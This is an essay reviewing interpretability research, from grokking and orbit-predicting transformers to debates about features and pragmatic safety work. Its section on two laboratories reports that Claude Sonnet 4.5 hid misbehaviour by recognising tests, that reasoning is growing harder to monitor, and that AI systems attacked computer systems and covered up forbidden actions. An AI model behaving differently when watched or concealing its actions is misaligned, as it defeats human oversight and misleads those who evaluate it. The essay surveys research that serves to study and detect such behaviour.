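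### Adding on a clock

*Modular addition* is addition that wraps round, as on a clock face, where five hours after nine is two. In January 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported that small networks trained on such tasks first memorised their training examples and got nearly everything else wrong. Long afterwards, with no change in the training, the networks began to get new examples right. Power and colleagues called this *grokking*.

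Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what one such network had learned. It was a transformer with a single layer, trained to add numbers modulo 113. It represented each number a as an angle, through cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combined the angles of the two inputs with the rules from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

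sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, it gave each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

The sum 5 + 4 modulo 7 shows how this works. With k = 1, each unit is a turn of 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 has cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975, and 4 has cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434. The first rule gives

(−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = −0.223

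and the second gives 0.975. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, or two units. The answer 2 therefore scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the remaining answers score less than zero.

For larger moduli, one frequency isn't enough. Modulo 113, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. But each frequency has a different closest wrong answer, so adding up several frequencies widens the gap. Modulo 7, the three frequencies k = 1, 2 and 3 together give the right answer a score of 3 and every wrong answer −0.5. Nanda's network used five frequencies. Removing those five from its outputs ruined its performance, while removing the others did no harm, which is good evidence that the network used this method. The trigonometric mechanism also formed gradually, well before the network started to get new sums right.

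The task's symmetry suggests why training arrives at sines and cosines. Adding 1 to both a and the answer turns one correct sum into another, so the task has the symmetry of a circle. Shifting a wave round a circle doesn't change its frequency, which makes waves natural building blocks for the problem. Depen Morwani and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem in late 2023. They studied networks with one layer of units that square their inputs, which lets the networks multiply because (x + y)² contains the term 2xy. Among all such networks with weights of a given total size, they looked for the one that gives the right answer the largest lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer. They proved that every unit in that network responds to a single frequency, and that all the frequencies occur.

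The theorem describes where training should end up if it finds the best solution. In 2025 Daniel Kunin and colleagues derived how training proceeds in a similar network that starts from very small weights. The network learns the frequencies one after another, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the numbers.

The theory doesn't match the original network in every detail. The theorem requires all 56 frequencies that exist modulo 113, whereas Nanda's transformer used five. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that modest changes to a network's design can make it learn a different procedure, which averages the two inputs' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. One therefore can't infer a network's method from the task alone.

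The explanation took about a year and used Fourier analysis, which dates from the early nineteenth century. Some of it seems to carry over to language models. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three models, each with six to eight billion weights, represent numbers partly as positions on circles, with periods such as 10 and 100, and appear to use the angles when they add. No theorem yet shows why training on text should lead models to do this.

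Nanda and colleagues also had an advantage that interpretability researchers usually lack. Addition has a short exact definition, and they could recognise the trigonometric rules. As Simon and colleagues point out, nobody can easily write down a formula that tells dogs from cats using pixel values, which is why people use neural networks for such tasks.

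## Does a network that predicts planetary orbits contain Newton's law?

Gravity, like modular addition, follows a short rule that people already know, so researchers can check whether a network trained on orbits has learned it. The results are more mixed than for addition. One network predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly but showed no sign of Newton's law on new tasks. Other researchers made a few changes to the training and could then read the force of gravity almost exactly from their network.

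### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets and a star with 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass. The data listed the positions of the bodies every week or every six months, and the network learned to predict the next position. To turn positions into tokens, Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins about 0.014 AU wide.

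The network's predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of a quantity's variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For predictions one step ahead, the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes each planet stays where it last was.

The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so each followed an exact ellipse. The training data therefore contained none of the departures from Kepler's ellipses that had convinced Newton's critics, and nothing in the data would lead the network to learn Newton's law rather than Kepler's.

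### The inductive bias probe

Accurate predictions don't show how a network makes them. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at how it handles a new task with very few examples. A few examples fit many different rules, and a learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to choose some of these rules over others. Someone who knows Newton's mechanics would expect a new quantity to depend on the *state*, meaning the planet's position and velocity relative to the star, and the two masses. The *inductive bias probe* tests whether a network does the same:

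1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, by adding up the numbers that describe the state with random weights.
2. Train the network further on 100 examples of this quantity. Researchers call such further training *fine-tuning*.
3. Do this for 100 invented quantities, starting from the original network each time. This gives 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Let every copy make predictions for the same new inputs.
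5. For each pair of inputs x and x′, measure how alike the predictions are: I(x, x′) = −average of [f_D(x) − f_D(x′)]², where f_D is the copy fine-tuned on data set D.
6. Compare the results with those of an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the state directly.

For example, two inputs can end in nearly the same state even though one lists positions every week and the other every six months. The oracle always gives them nearly the same value, and a network that relies on the state should too. But the transformer often gave different predictions for very similar states, and similar predictions for very different states.

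### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict gravity itself. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems with one planet each. To see what law the predictions followed, they used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of the predictions gave five formulas, in which m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass and r the distance between them:

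| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45]/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The search method wasn't the problem, since it found Newton's law in all five samples when Vafa and colleagues applied it to a simple model that looked up the most similar known states.

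The researchers concluded that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network, on random samples from one set of test orbits. The formulas are better evidence that no short formula fits the network's predictions than that the network contains five laws.

In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 language models a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at other points were poor, although such models can recite Newton's law. Much stronger models have appeared since.

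### Legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to two simpler problems. In one, a marker moves left or right along a line of two to five positions, and the state is its position. In the other, the network is given the moves of a game of Othello, and the state is the board. This time the invented quantity was a 0 or 1, assigned to each state at random.

Networks did well on the line when it had two positions and worse as the number rose to five, although they always predicted legal moves. In Othello, the transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9 percent of the time. But in the probe it was no better than a transformer that had never seen Othello at treating identical boards alike (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect), and it was worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84).

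The networks were especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves, which a network doesn't need to tell apart to predict legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

Training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy from 75 to 96 percent at telling which colour held more squares, so the network had learned something about the board that its probe scores did not reflect.

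### Seven thousand unrelated places

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure on orbits to the bins. The transformer starts with a random list of 768 numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to these lists in Vafa's trained network and recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. For values spread evenly over 100 AU, that means a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn, and a network can't calculate an inverse-square force if it can't tell how far apart two bodies are.

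This may overstate how much information about the coordinates was lost. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the network could store the coordinates in a form that a linear probe misses. Its accurate predictions also suggest that later layers recovered much of the missing information.

In experiments with simple waves, more data improved the map of space and more bins made it worse. According to a formula fitted to the results, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

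One remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions, small errors build up until the predicted planet crashes into the star or escapes. Bins limit this buildup by rounding each prediction to one of a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better than the best choice of bins at every amount of data they tried.

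### Two positions or a hundred

Even with better coordinates, whether the network learned Newton's law depended on its *context length*, the number of past positions it can use at once.

Newton's law needs only two. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t and a is its acceleration, then over a short time Δ

r(t + Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) + aΔ²

The first two terms continue the last step in a straight line, and the third adds the effect of gravity. In Liu's simulations Δ was 0.2, and the units made the acceleration equal to 1 at distance 1. Suppose a planet on a circle of radius 1 has just moved from (0.9801, −0.1987) to (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity pulls it back by 0.04, to (0.9799, 0.1987), which is close to the true next position of (0.9801, 0.1987).

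A network could also use many past positions to work out the ellipse and then continue along it. Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes for the quantities that each method needs:

| Past positions | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The quantities for the ellipse were the lengths of its axes and the vector along its long axis that Pauli used for hydrogen. An R² of 0.9 means a typical error of 32 percent of the quantity's standard deviation, compared with 3 percent for an R² of 0.999.

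The networks with longer contexts also predicted positions far ahead more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many slightly wrong positions is more reliable than a step calculated from two. Anyone who chose between the networks by accuracy would therefore have chosen one that fits Kepler's ellipses over one that calculates Newton's force.

The same data can thus support quite different internal descriptions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) illustrates this with two programs that predict where Mars will appear in the sky. One draws smooth curves through past positions, and the other calculates the orbits of Mars and the Earth. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the orbit study, Liu suggests training networks on more varied tasks. Newton's law still applies when bodies move chaotically, but fitting ellipses fails.

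Liu's experiment was simpler than Vafa's. It had one planet and a fixed star of constant mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and the network could not have learned how gravity depends on mass. Liu and colleagues also tried a context of two because they knew the form of Newton's equation. Someone who didn't know the law would have had less reason to choose two.

### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

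In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object that fine-tuning can destroy what a network has learned. They repeated Vafa's orbit experiment, but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to one of its later layers. On orbits unlike those in training, the probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the true force. After they fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning had made the planet's speed and distance harder to read from the network, but not the mass.

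Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the Sun. This criticism is fair for Vafa's test on our solar system, but the data behind the five strange formulas included stars of many masses. The linear probe did not yield Newton's law either. Symbolic regression on its output gave 1/r² plus a leftover function of the distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law has the product of the two masses divided by r².

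Both studies could be right. The force may be roughly readable from a network that nevertheless doesn't rely on it when learning something new.

Later work has improved such networks without giving them Newton's law. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained some networks to output a planet's angular momentum as well as predict its position. This cut the average squared error of long forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14 square AU, although the results varied a lot between training runs. Other changes, including measuring positions relative to the star, raised the agreement between predicted and true force directions after fine-tuning from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect, but this result comes from a single training run. Adding bodies that had no influence on the first planet still disrupted the forecasts.

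Networks trained on real images have similar trouble with force. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) found that most of those tested detect when a robot touches an object but not how hard the robot presses. The best one accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in force.

### Readable or used?

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested whether networks use the conserved quantities that a probe can read from their activations. They trained networks to predict motion, found the direction that encodes such a quantity, and replaced its value with one from another example. For a body pulled towards a fixed centre, a probe could read the angular momentum with an R² of 0.99, but replacing it left the next prediction essentially unchanged.

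Those networks received the body's position and velocity, so they didn't need its angular momentum. Liu's network with 100 positions received only noisy positions, and information about the ellipse would have helped it predict the orbit. But Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they did not establish that the network used the ellipse.

Interventions can also reveal structure that a network's mistakes hide. In 2024 Vafa and others trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan and tried to reconstruct a street map from the routes that one of them produced, but the map was a tangle. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network and found an accurate map inside it. They changed its activations to represent the taxi as being next to its destination, and for 99 percent of the intersections they could test, the network took the correct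 last turn at least once. Its illegal turns came mostly from interference between the overlapping codes for different intersections. As with the Othello boards, intersections with the same legal turns had similar codes, so many of the mix-ups were harmless.

A simpler physical system gave a clearer result. The research institute IAIFI reports that a transformer trained on the motion of an oscillator computes the matrix exponential, a standard tool for solving the equations that describe this motion. The evidence included interventions as well as correlations.

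### Quantities without names

To fit a probe, a researcher needs the correct value of the quantity for many inputs. In 1610 Kepler could have fitted one for the long axis of a planet's ellipse, but not for the force of gravity, because nobody had defined it. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, and Vafa's inductive bias probe shares it, since the user must specify the state in advance. If a network described orbits without using force or ellipses, low scores for both would show that it used something else, but not what it used.

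Liu considers extracting such unfamiliar theories the real challenge. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) describes one approach, tested on a network trained only on video of a pendulum. The method searches, without labels, for a quantity that stays nearly constant in the network's own predictions. It relies on the general idea of a conserved quantity, but nobody has to specify which quantity. In this case, physicists already knew that an ideal pendulum conserves energy, so the result could be compared with the energy.

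## Are neural network internals waiting for a missing formalism?

If a network tracked a quantity that nobody had defined, rather than a familiar one like a pendulum's energy, researchers could look directly at it and see only disorder. Some people think we are roughly in this situation and that a theory is coming. Others think existing mathematics is enough and that researchers have been taking networks apart in the wrong way. Sceptics doubt that any short account of a large network exists. Two leading interpretability teams have decided that they can't delay safety work until the question is settled.

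### A neuron for entropy

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq described such a case in a comment on Lawrence Chan's *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. In his example, a network monitors a physical system, and one direction in its activations tracks the system's entropy. A researcher who knows little thermodynamics notices that the activation rises when the system gets warmer, and sometimes also when two separate pockets of different gases mix. The researcher concludes that the direction is *polysemantic*, the field's word for a neuron or direction that responds to several unrelated things.

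Warming and mixing are in fact related, because entropy depends on the number of ways in which the molecules could be arranged:

S = k log W

Here W is the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside, and k is a constant. Heating gives the molecules more ways to share their energy, and mixing gives them more places to be. Quanta Magazine (2024) uses the same reasoning to explain why heat flows from hot to cold and why liquids mix. In each case, mixed-up arrangements far outnumber tidy ones.

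Suppose two different gases each fill half of a box and someone removes the partition. Each of the N molecules now has twice as much room, so W grows by a factor of 2^N and S rises by Nk log 2. Heating a simple gas such as helium in a sealed container from T₁ to T₂ raises S by (3/2)Nk log(T₂/T₁). The two changes are equal when T₂/T₁ is 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, so mixing the gases at 300 kelvin would move the activation as far as heating them to 476 kelvin. The formula also predicts that removing the partition doesn't change the entropy if both halves hold the same gas, which the puzzled researcher would be unlikely to guess.

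Chan replied that he had thought of such cases as computations that mix several natural concepts, since nobody observes entropy directly. But he agreed the central point was that we may not understand a concept.

Bushnaq's example is hypothetical, and a muddle can have duller causes. Chan's post describes a network that multiplies two numbers by means of the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

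For 7 and 3 this gives 25 − 4 = 21. Some of the network's neurons respond to x + y, so they fire when either number is large and look polysemantic to anyone who changes one number at a time. The researcher needs only school algebra and a better choice of coordinates.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues make the most detailed case that a theory is coming. They call it *learning mechanics*, because researchers would use it to calculate how a network's weights change during training, much as physicists use mechanics to calculate how bodies move. They cite five lines of evidence: simple models that theorists can solve exactly, limits in which networks become infinitely large, empirical laws such as scaling laws, theories of the settings that engineers choose before training, and behaviour that very different networks share.

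The *deep linear network* is a good example of a solvable model. Its layers only multiply. In the smallest version the output is w₂w₁x and the right answer is sx, where s is the strength of the pattern to be learned. If the two weights start out equal, the inputs have an average square of 1 and the training steps are very small, then the product a = w₁w₂ obeys

da/dτ = 2a(s − a)

where τ is training time. Starting from a = 0.001, the network gets halfway to the right answer at τ = 0.85 if s is 5, but only at τ = 3.45 if s is 1. A single layer that starts from zero would get halfway at the same time for both. A deep network with many patterns to learn therefore picks them up one after another, strongest first, as Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

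The study of infinite width has already been useful to engineers. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of n units and multiplies the sum by c. If all the units contribute equally, each unit's output has to change by 1/(cn) to change the result by 1. When c is 1/√n and there are 10,000 units, that is only 0.01, and it shrinks towards zero in wider networks. The network then fits its data while its units learn almost nothing new, which theorists call *lazy* training. When c is 1/n, each unit's output has to change by 1 at any width, so the units do learn. Greg Yang and colleagues turned this analysis into rules for adjusting the training settings as networks get wider, which let engineers find a good step size on a small model and reuse it on a large one. But the theory is exact only at infinite width, and it doesn't fully explain why the rules work so well at ordinary widths.

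Some evidence of shared behaviour comes from image generators, where two quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Language and vision models also seem to represent things more similarly as they improve, although a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues found that this depends on the measure of similarity used.

Sceptics say that researchers have been looking for a theory for decades and would have found one by now if one existed. Simon and colleagues answer that large networks are recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. The historical median of about 50 years is consistent with the last point.

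But their evidence supports a new theory more than a new formalism. Most of the mathematics comes from physics and statistics, and the theory would mainly describe averages over a whole network. Simon and colleagues expect it to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They leave those questions to mechanistic interpretability, which they hope to give firmer foundations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is among the works they cite as calling for such foundations.

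They hope to settle ten questions within a decade, including how to define a *feature*. Interpretability researchers say that networks represent features, such as "this text is in French", but Chan writes that he knows of no good definition of the word. This is the closest thing the field has to a missing formalism. Dirac's delta function also lacked a definition for years, but Dirac could say exactly how to calculate with it, and nobody has an equally precise rule for features.

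### Taking networks apart differently

Lee Sharkey, of the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks that the missing concepts may not be far away. In June 2025 he used Kuhn's ideas to divide the field's history into two waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers studied single neurons and ran into polysemantic ones. In the second, they blamed polysemanticity on superposition, in which features outnumber dimensions and overlap. Their main tool for unpacking the features was the *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites a list of activations a as a sum of directions from a long dictionary:

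a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training penalises both the error in this sum and the size of the coefficients f, so only a few coefficients are nonzero for any one input. Many of the directions d had an obvious meaning. But anomalies accumulated, and by 2025 Sharkey thought the second wave was in crisis.

A thought experiment by Jake Mendel shows one way such a dictionary can mislead. Suppose a network describes animals by leg length and tail length, and it only sees three species. A dictionary with one direction for each species needs only one direction to describe an animal, rather than the two needed with one direction for each length, so the training penalty tends to produce the species dictionary. A label such as "giraffe" would look clear, but the two quantities the network actually uses would not appear in the dictionary. Ptolemy's circles likewise fitted the planets' motions well without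 being real parts of the system.

Sharkey and his colleagues have been working on *parameter decomposition*, which splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. The parts have to add up to the original weights, each part should be simple, and any one input should need only a few of them. If one part stores the fact that the sky is blue, for example, deleting it shouldn't affect how the network processes a sentence about tax law. On this view, the basic unit of a network is a mechanism, and a feature is whatever property of the input activates a mechanism. The approach uses only existing mathematics. Sharkey said in 2025 that the methods were not yet robust enough to use on large models.

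Adam Shai, another researcher, doubted that this was a new way of thinking. He took several sentences from Sharkey's post, replaced "parameter" with "activation", and found that they described the existing methods just as well. Sharkey replied that he had not claimed to have a new paradigm and that his approach kept most of the second wave's ideas.

The two also discussed why neuroscientists, from whom the field inherited most of its concepts, have made slow progress with brains. Sharkey had stressed how hard brains are to study. Shai suspected that the framework is wrong, because artificial networks are easy to experiment on and researchers using the same concepts haven't made much progress on them either. He called this weak evidence. Sharkey agreed that the right framework might be missing, but said we can't infer from slow progress how far from current ideas to look for it. That seems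 right, since Einstein already had the Riemann tensor in his notebook in 1912 and was delayed by a mistaken expectation about weak gravity.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, also at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on single neurons too early and had misread their best-known examples of superposition. The researchers who first studied InceptionV1, an early image model, could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to its design, and found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that branch out as they grow. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which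 doesn't contain "iy" at all.

Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, suggest that about 90 percent of its neurons have one main job in each direction of activation, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of a model's neurons. He warns that the new figures depend on the thresholds chosen.

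If he is right, researchers need neither new mathematics nor a second network to untangle the first. But Bushnaq's entropy direction might well pass such an audit, because an auditor could label it "warm systems, with a small offshoot about gases" and count it as understood. A label that fits a neuron on ordinary text may also fail in unexpected situations. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that people wanted interpretability largely because models behave in new and sometimes harmful ways in such situations.

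### Perhaps no short account exists

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that the whole project can work. They point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that does the same. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

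A shorter explanation also has to leave things out. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it will leave out the rare cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and safety failures are most likely. They cite several disappointing results. In 2021 researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla that perform one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

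Searches of this kind take a lot of computation because the number of combinations to test grows so quickly. In a model with 1,000 parts, removing each part in turn takes 1,000 experiments. But other parts often compensate for a missing one, so removing a single part may reveal nothing. Testing every pair takes 499,500 experiments, testing every group of three takes about 166 million, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups of ten. Researchers therefore have to use shortcuts, which can miss parts that compensate for each other.

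*The limited upside of interpretability* raises a more fundamental problem, arguing that an advanced AI acting in the world is plausibly *computationally irreducible*, meaning that nobody can find out what it will do faster than by running it. The most efficient way to predict its behaviour would then be to run it in that same environment.

Irreducibility would limit prediction more than explanation. Newton's theory explains the combined motions of the planets, even though astronomers still compute them step by step. According to the same post, coarser models of a complex system still have a realistic chance of making reliable predictions.

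Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar concession when they point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule. But meteorologists do have equations for pressure, temperature and wind, so the comparison counts against explaining a network neuron by neuron while leaving room for a formalism at a higher level. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and changes them directly. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge.

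Their point about compression is harder to answer. They would expect that if a task has a compact explanation, a short computer program can do it without a network. Addition on a clock fits that expectation. A network that learned it had roughly 200,000 weights, and its method fits into two lines of trigonometry, but a short program can do the same task, whereas nobody has a short program that writes good English.

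Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect the opposite. They argue that a trained network contains implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They also insist that a proper explanation must describe causes inside the model and be falsifiable. Their principle of *explanatory optimism* is a conjecture, which they consider necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed. So far the evidence for it comes mostly from small networks and fragments of large ones.

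The disagreement is partly about what counts as a short explanation. Qwen3-32B has more than a million neurons, so a ten-word label for each would total more than ten million words. Nobody could hold that in mind, but people could search it, as biologists search a genome. Hendrycks and Hiscott would then be right that a paragraph can't explain the network, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi could still be right that explanations exist.

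### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced late in 2025 that it had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. The team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measures its progress on concrete tasks.

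Its main example comes from Anthropic. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour at all on the company's existing tests. The reason was that the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took a pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference between the model's activations on them as a direction v that stood for "this is a test". They then subtracted a multiple of v while the model was running:

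a_new = a − c·v

The model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time when its awareness of being tested was partly suppressed. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of research on them.

Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it judged them by the wrong measure. The team kept reducing the error with which the autoencoders' dictionaries reproduced the network's activations, but couldn't say what a smaller error was good for. It learned more from practical tests, such as one of its prediction that detectors built on dictionary entries would work better on unfamiliar data, which mostly proved false. The dictionaries did help researchers discover things they hadn't thought to look for.

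Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. In his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he urged other researchers to tie their work to tasks with measurable results. The team doesn't rule out that full reverse-engineering could succeed with enough time, but calls that work one bet among several.

Anthropic held on to the larger goal for longer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in April 2025 that he hoped for something like an MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on 3 December 2026, that the team had shifted substantially over the past year towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that monitoring models by reading their written reasoning may be getting less reliable.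 Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Lindsey says the team has found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable.

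Google DeepMind wants its interpretability work to pay off within about ten years. A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objected that nobody can plan the most important discoveries like this. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them, so a rule of pursuing only what should work within ten years would have been a poor guide. Only 2 of the 20 closed gaps in the historical table were that short, but researchers took only about a year to explain how a neural network does modular addition.

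The history of the steam engine partly supports both sides. Mine owners would have been foolish to wait for Carnot's theory, but they could not have found the maximum efficiency of an engine by tinkering. A similar question arises about experiments that suppress Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Google DeepMind says that a core difficulty in such experiments is making sure that the change in behaviour comes from suppressing that awareness and not from a side effect of altering the activations. Settling that requires understanding at least part of the mechanism.

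### How networks differ from planets and atoms

People already know the equations that govern a network. Bohr needed the electron, the nucleus and Planck's constant before he could explain Balmer's formula, but every step of a network's training and operation is on record. This is why Simon and colleagues say that the obstacle is complexity. Knowing the equations should shorten the gap between finding a formula and explaining it, since nobody has to discover a new particle first. In four of the historical cases people had the equations from the start, and the gaps ranged from 7 years (Feigenbaum's constant) to 205 (the planetary series). But physicists have had the equations for turbulence since the 1840s and still can't explain it fully. Nobody has a good theory of the text and images that networks learn from, either, so part of the problem is still empirical.

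Anyone with a network's weights can also intervene exactly, by setting an activation to any value and running the network again, whereas Kepler couldn't move Jupiter to see what would happen to Mars. This should shorten the gap considerably, but only for people who know what to change. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a simulated 1970s microprocessor while it ran video games. They disabled its transistors one at a time and found some that only a single game needed. That told them very little about how the chip works, because no transistor's function is to run a particular game.

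Networks store facts as well as laws, which should lengthen the gap and may keep part of it open for ever. Suppose a model has memorised the birthdays of a million people. Picking out one date from a hundred years takes about 15 bits, so the whole list takes about two megabytes. No theory could shorten the list, because birthdays don't follow from anything. A theory could still explain how a network stores and retrieves such facts, just as Newton's theory explains how planets move but not how many there are. Other patterns fall between facts and laws, being neither arbitrary nor simple. Amodei notes that AI has become much better at predicting DNA and protein data, but that people often find the patterns hard to understand and gain no biological insight from them.

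Neural networks change every year, whereas hydrogen stayed the same during the 28 years between Balmer's formula and its explanation. The transformer did not exist 28 years ago. These changes should delay any explanation tied to one design, but they matter less for general laws, since Carnot's limit holds for engines he never saw. Engineers can also change networks to make them easier to understand, while astronomers could not change the planets. The changes to InceptionV1 had that effect by accident. Google DeepMind sees some progress on models designed to be interpretable, but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most advanced systems. Some recent changes make networks harder to understand, such as having models work for a long time with outside tools.

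Finally, AI systems may do the theorising. Sceptics have used this as a reason not to bother with theory. Simon and colleagues replied in April 2026 that AI was unlikely to solve the problem suddenly and on its own, that human experts working with AI would probably make the breakthroughs, and that people who want to oversee AI need a theory they can read. Seven months later Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis by working with Claude. That fits their forecast of collaboration and suggests that the gap could be much shorter than in past cases. But experts couldn't at first understand the proof, although a program could check it line by line. No such program exists for explanations of networks, so researchers would have to test an AI's explanation by using it to predict what happens when they change the network.

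### What each answer predicts

| Difference from the historical cases | Effect on the gap | If a theory is coming | If better parts are needed | If no short account exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We have the equations | Shorter | Solvable models become steadily more realistic | Existing mathematics is enough | Solvable models stay far from real ones |
| Interventions are exact | Shorter | Theorists can quickly discard wrong ideas | The right parts predict what removing them does | Every proposed mechanism has many exceptions |
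| Networks store facts | Longer, partly without end | The theory covers storage, but not the facts | The result is a long, searchable catalogue | Exceptions take up most of any accurate account |
| Designs change every year | Longer | The same laws hold for new designs | The methods carry over, but the catalogue doesn't | Each model needs a fresh study |
| AI can do research | Shorter | AI helps to derive laws that people can use | AI finds and tests parts by the million | AI finds accounts too long for people to follow |

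The pragmatic position is compatible with all three outcomes. It implies that over the next ten years, simple tools will do better on practical safety tasks than tools built for full understanding. An important task that only tools built for full understanding could handle would be evidence against it.

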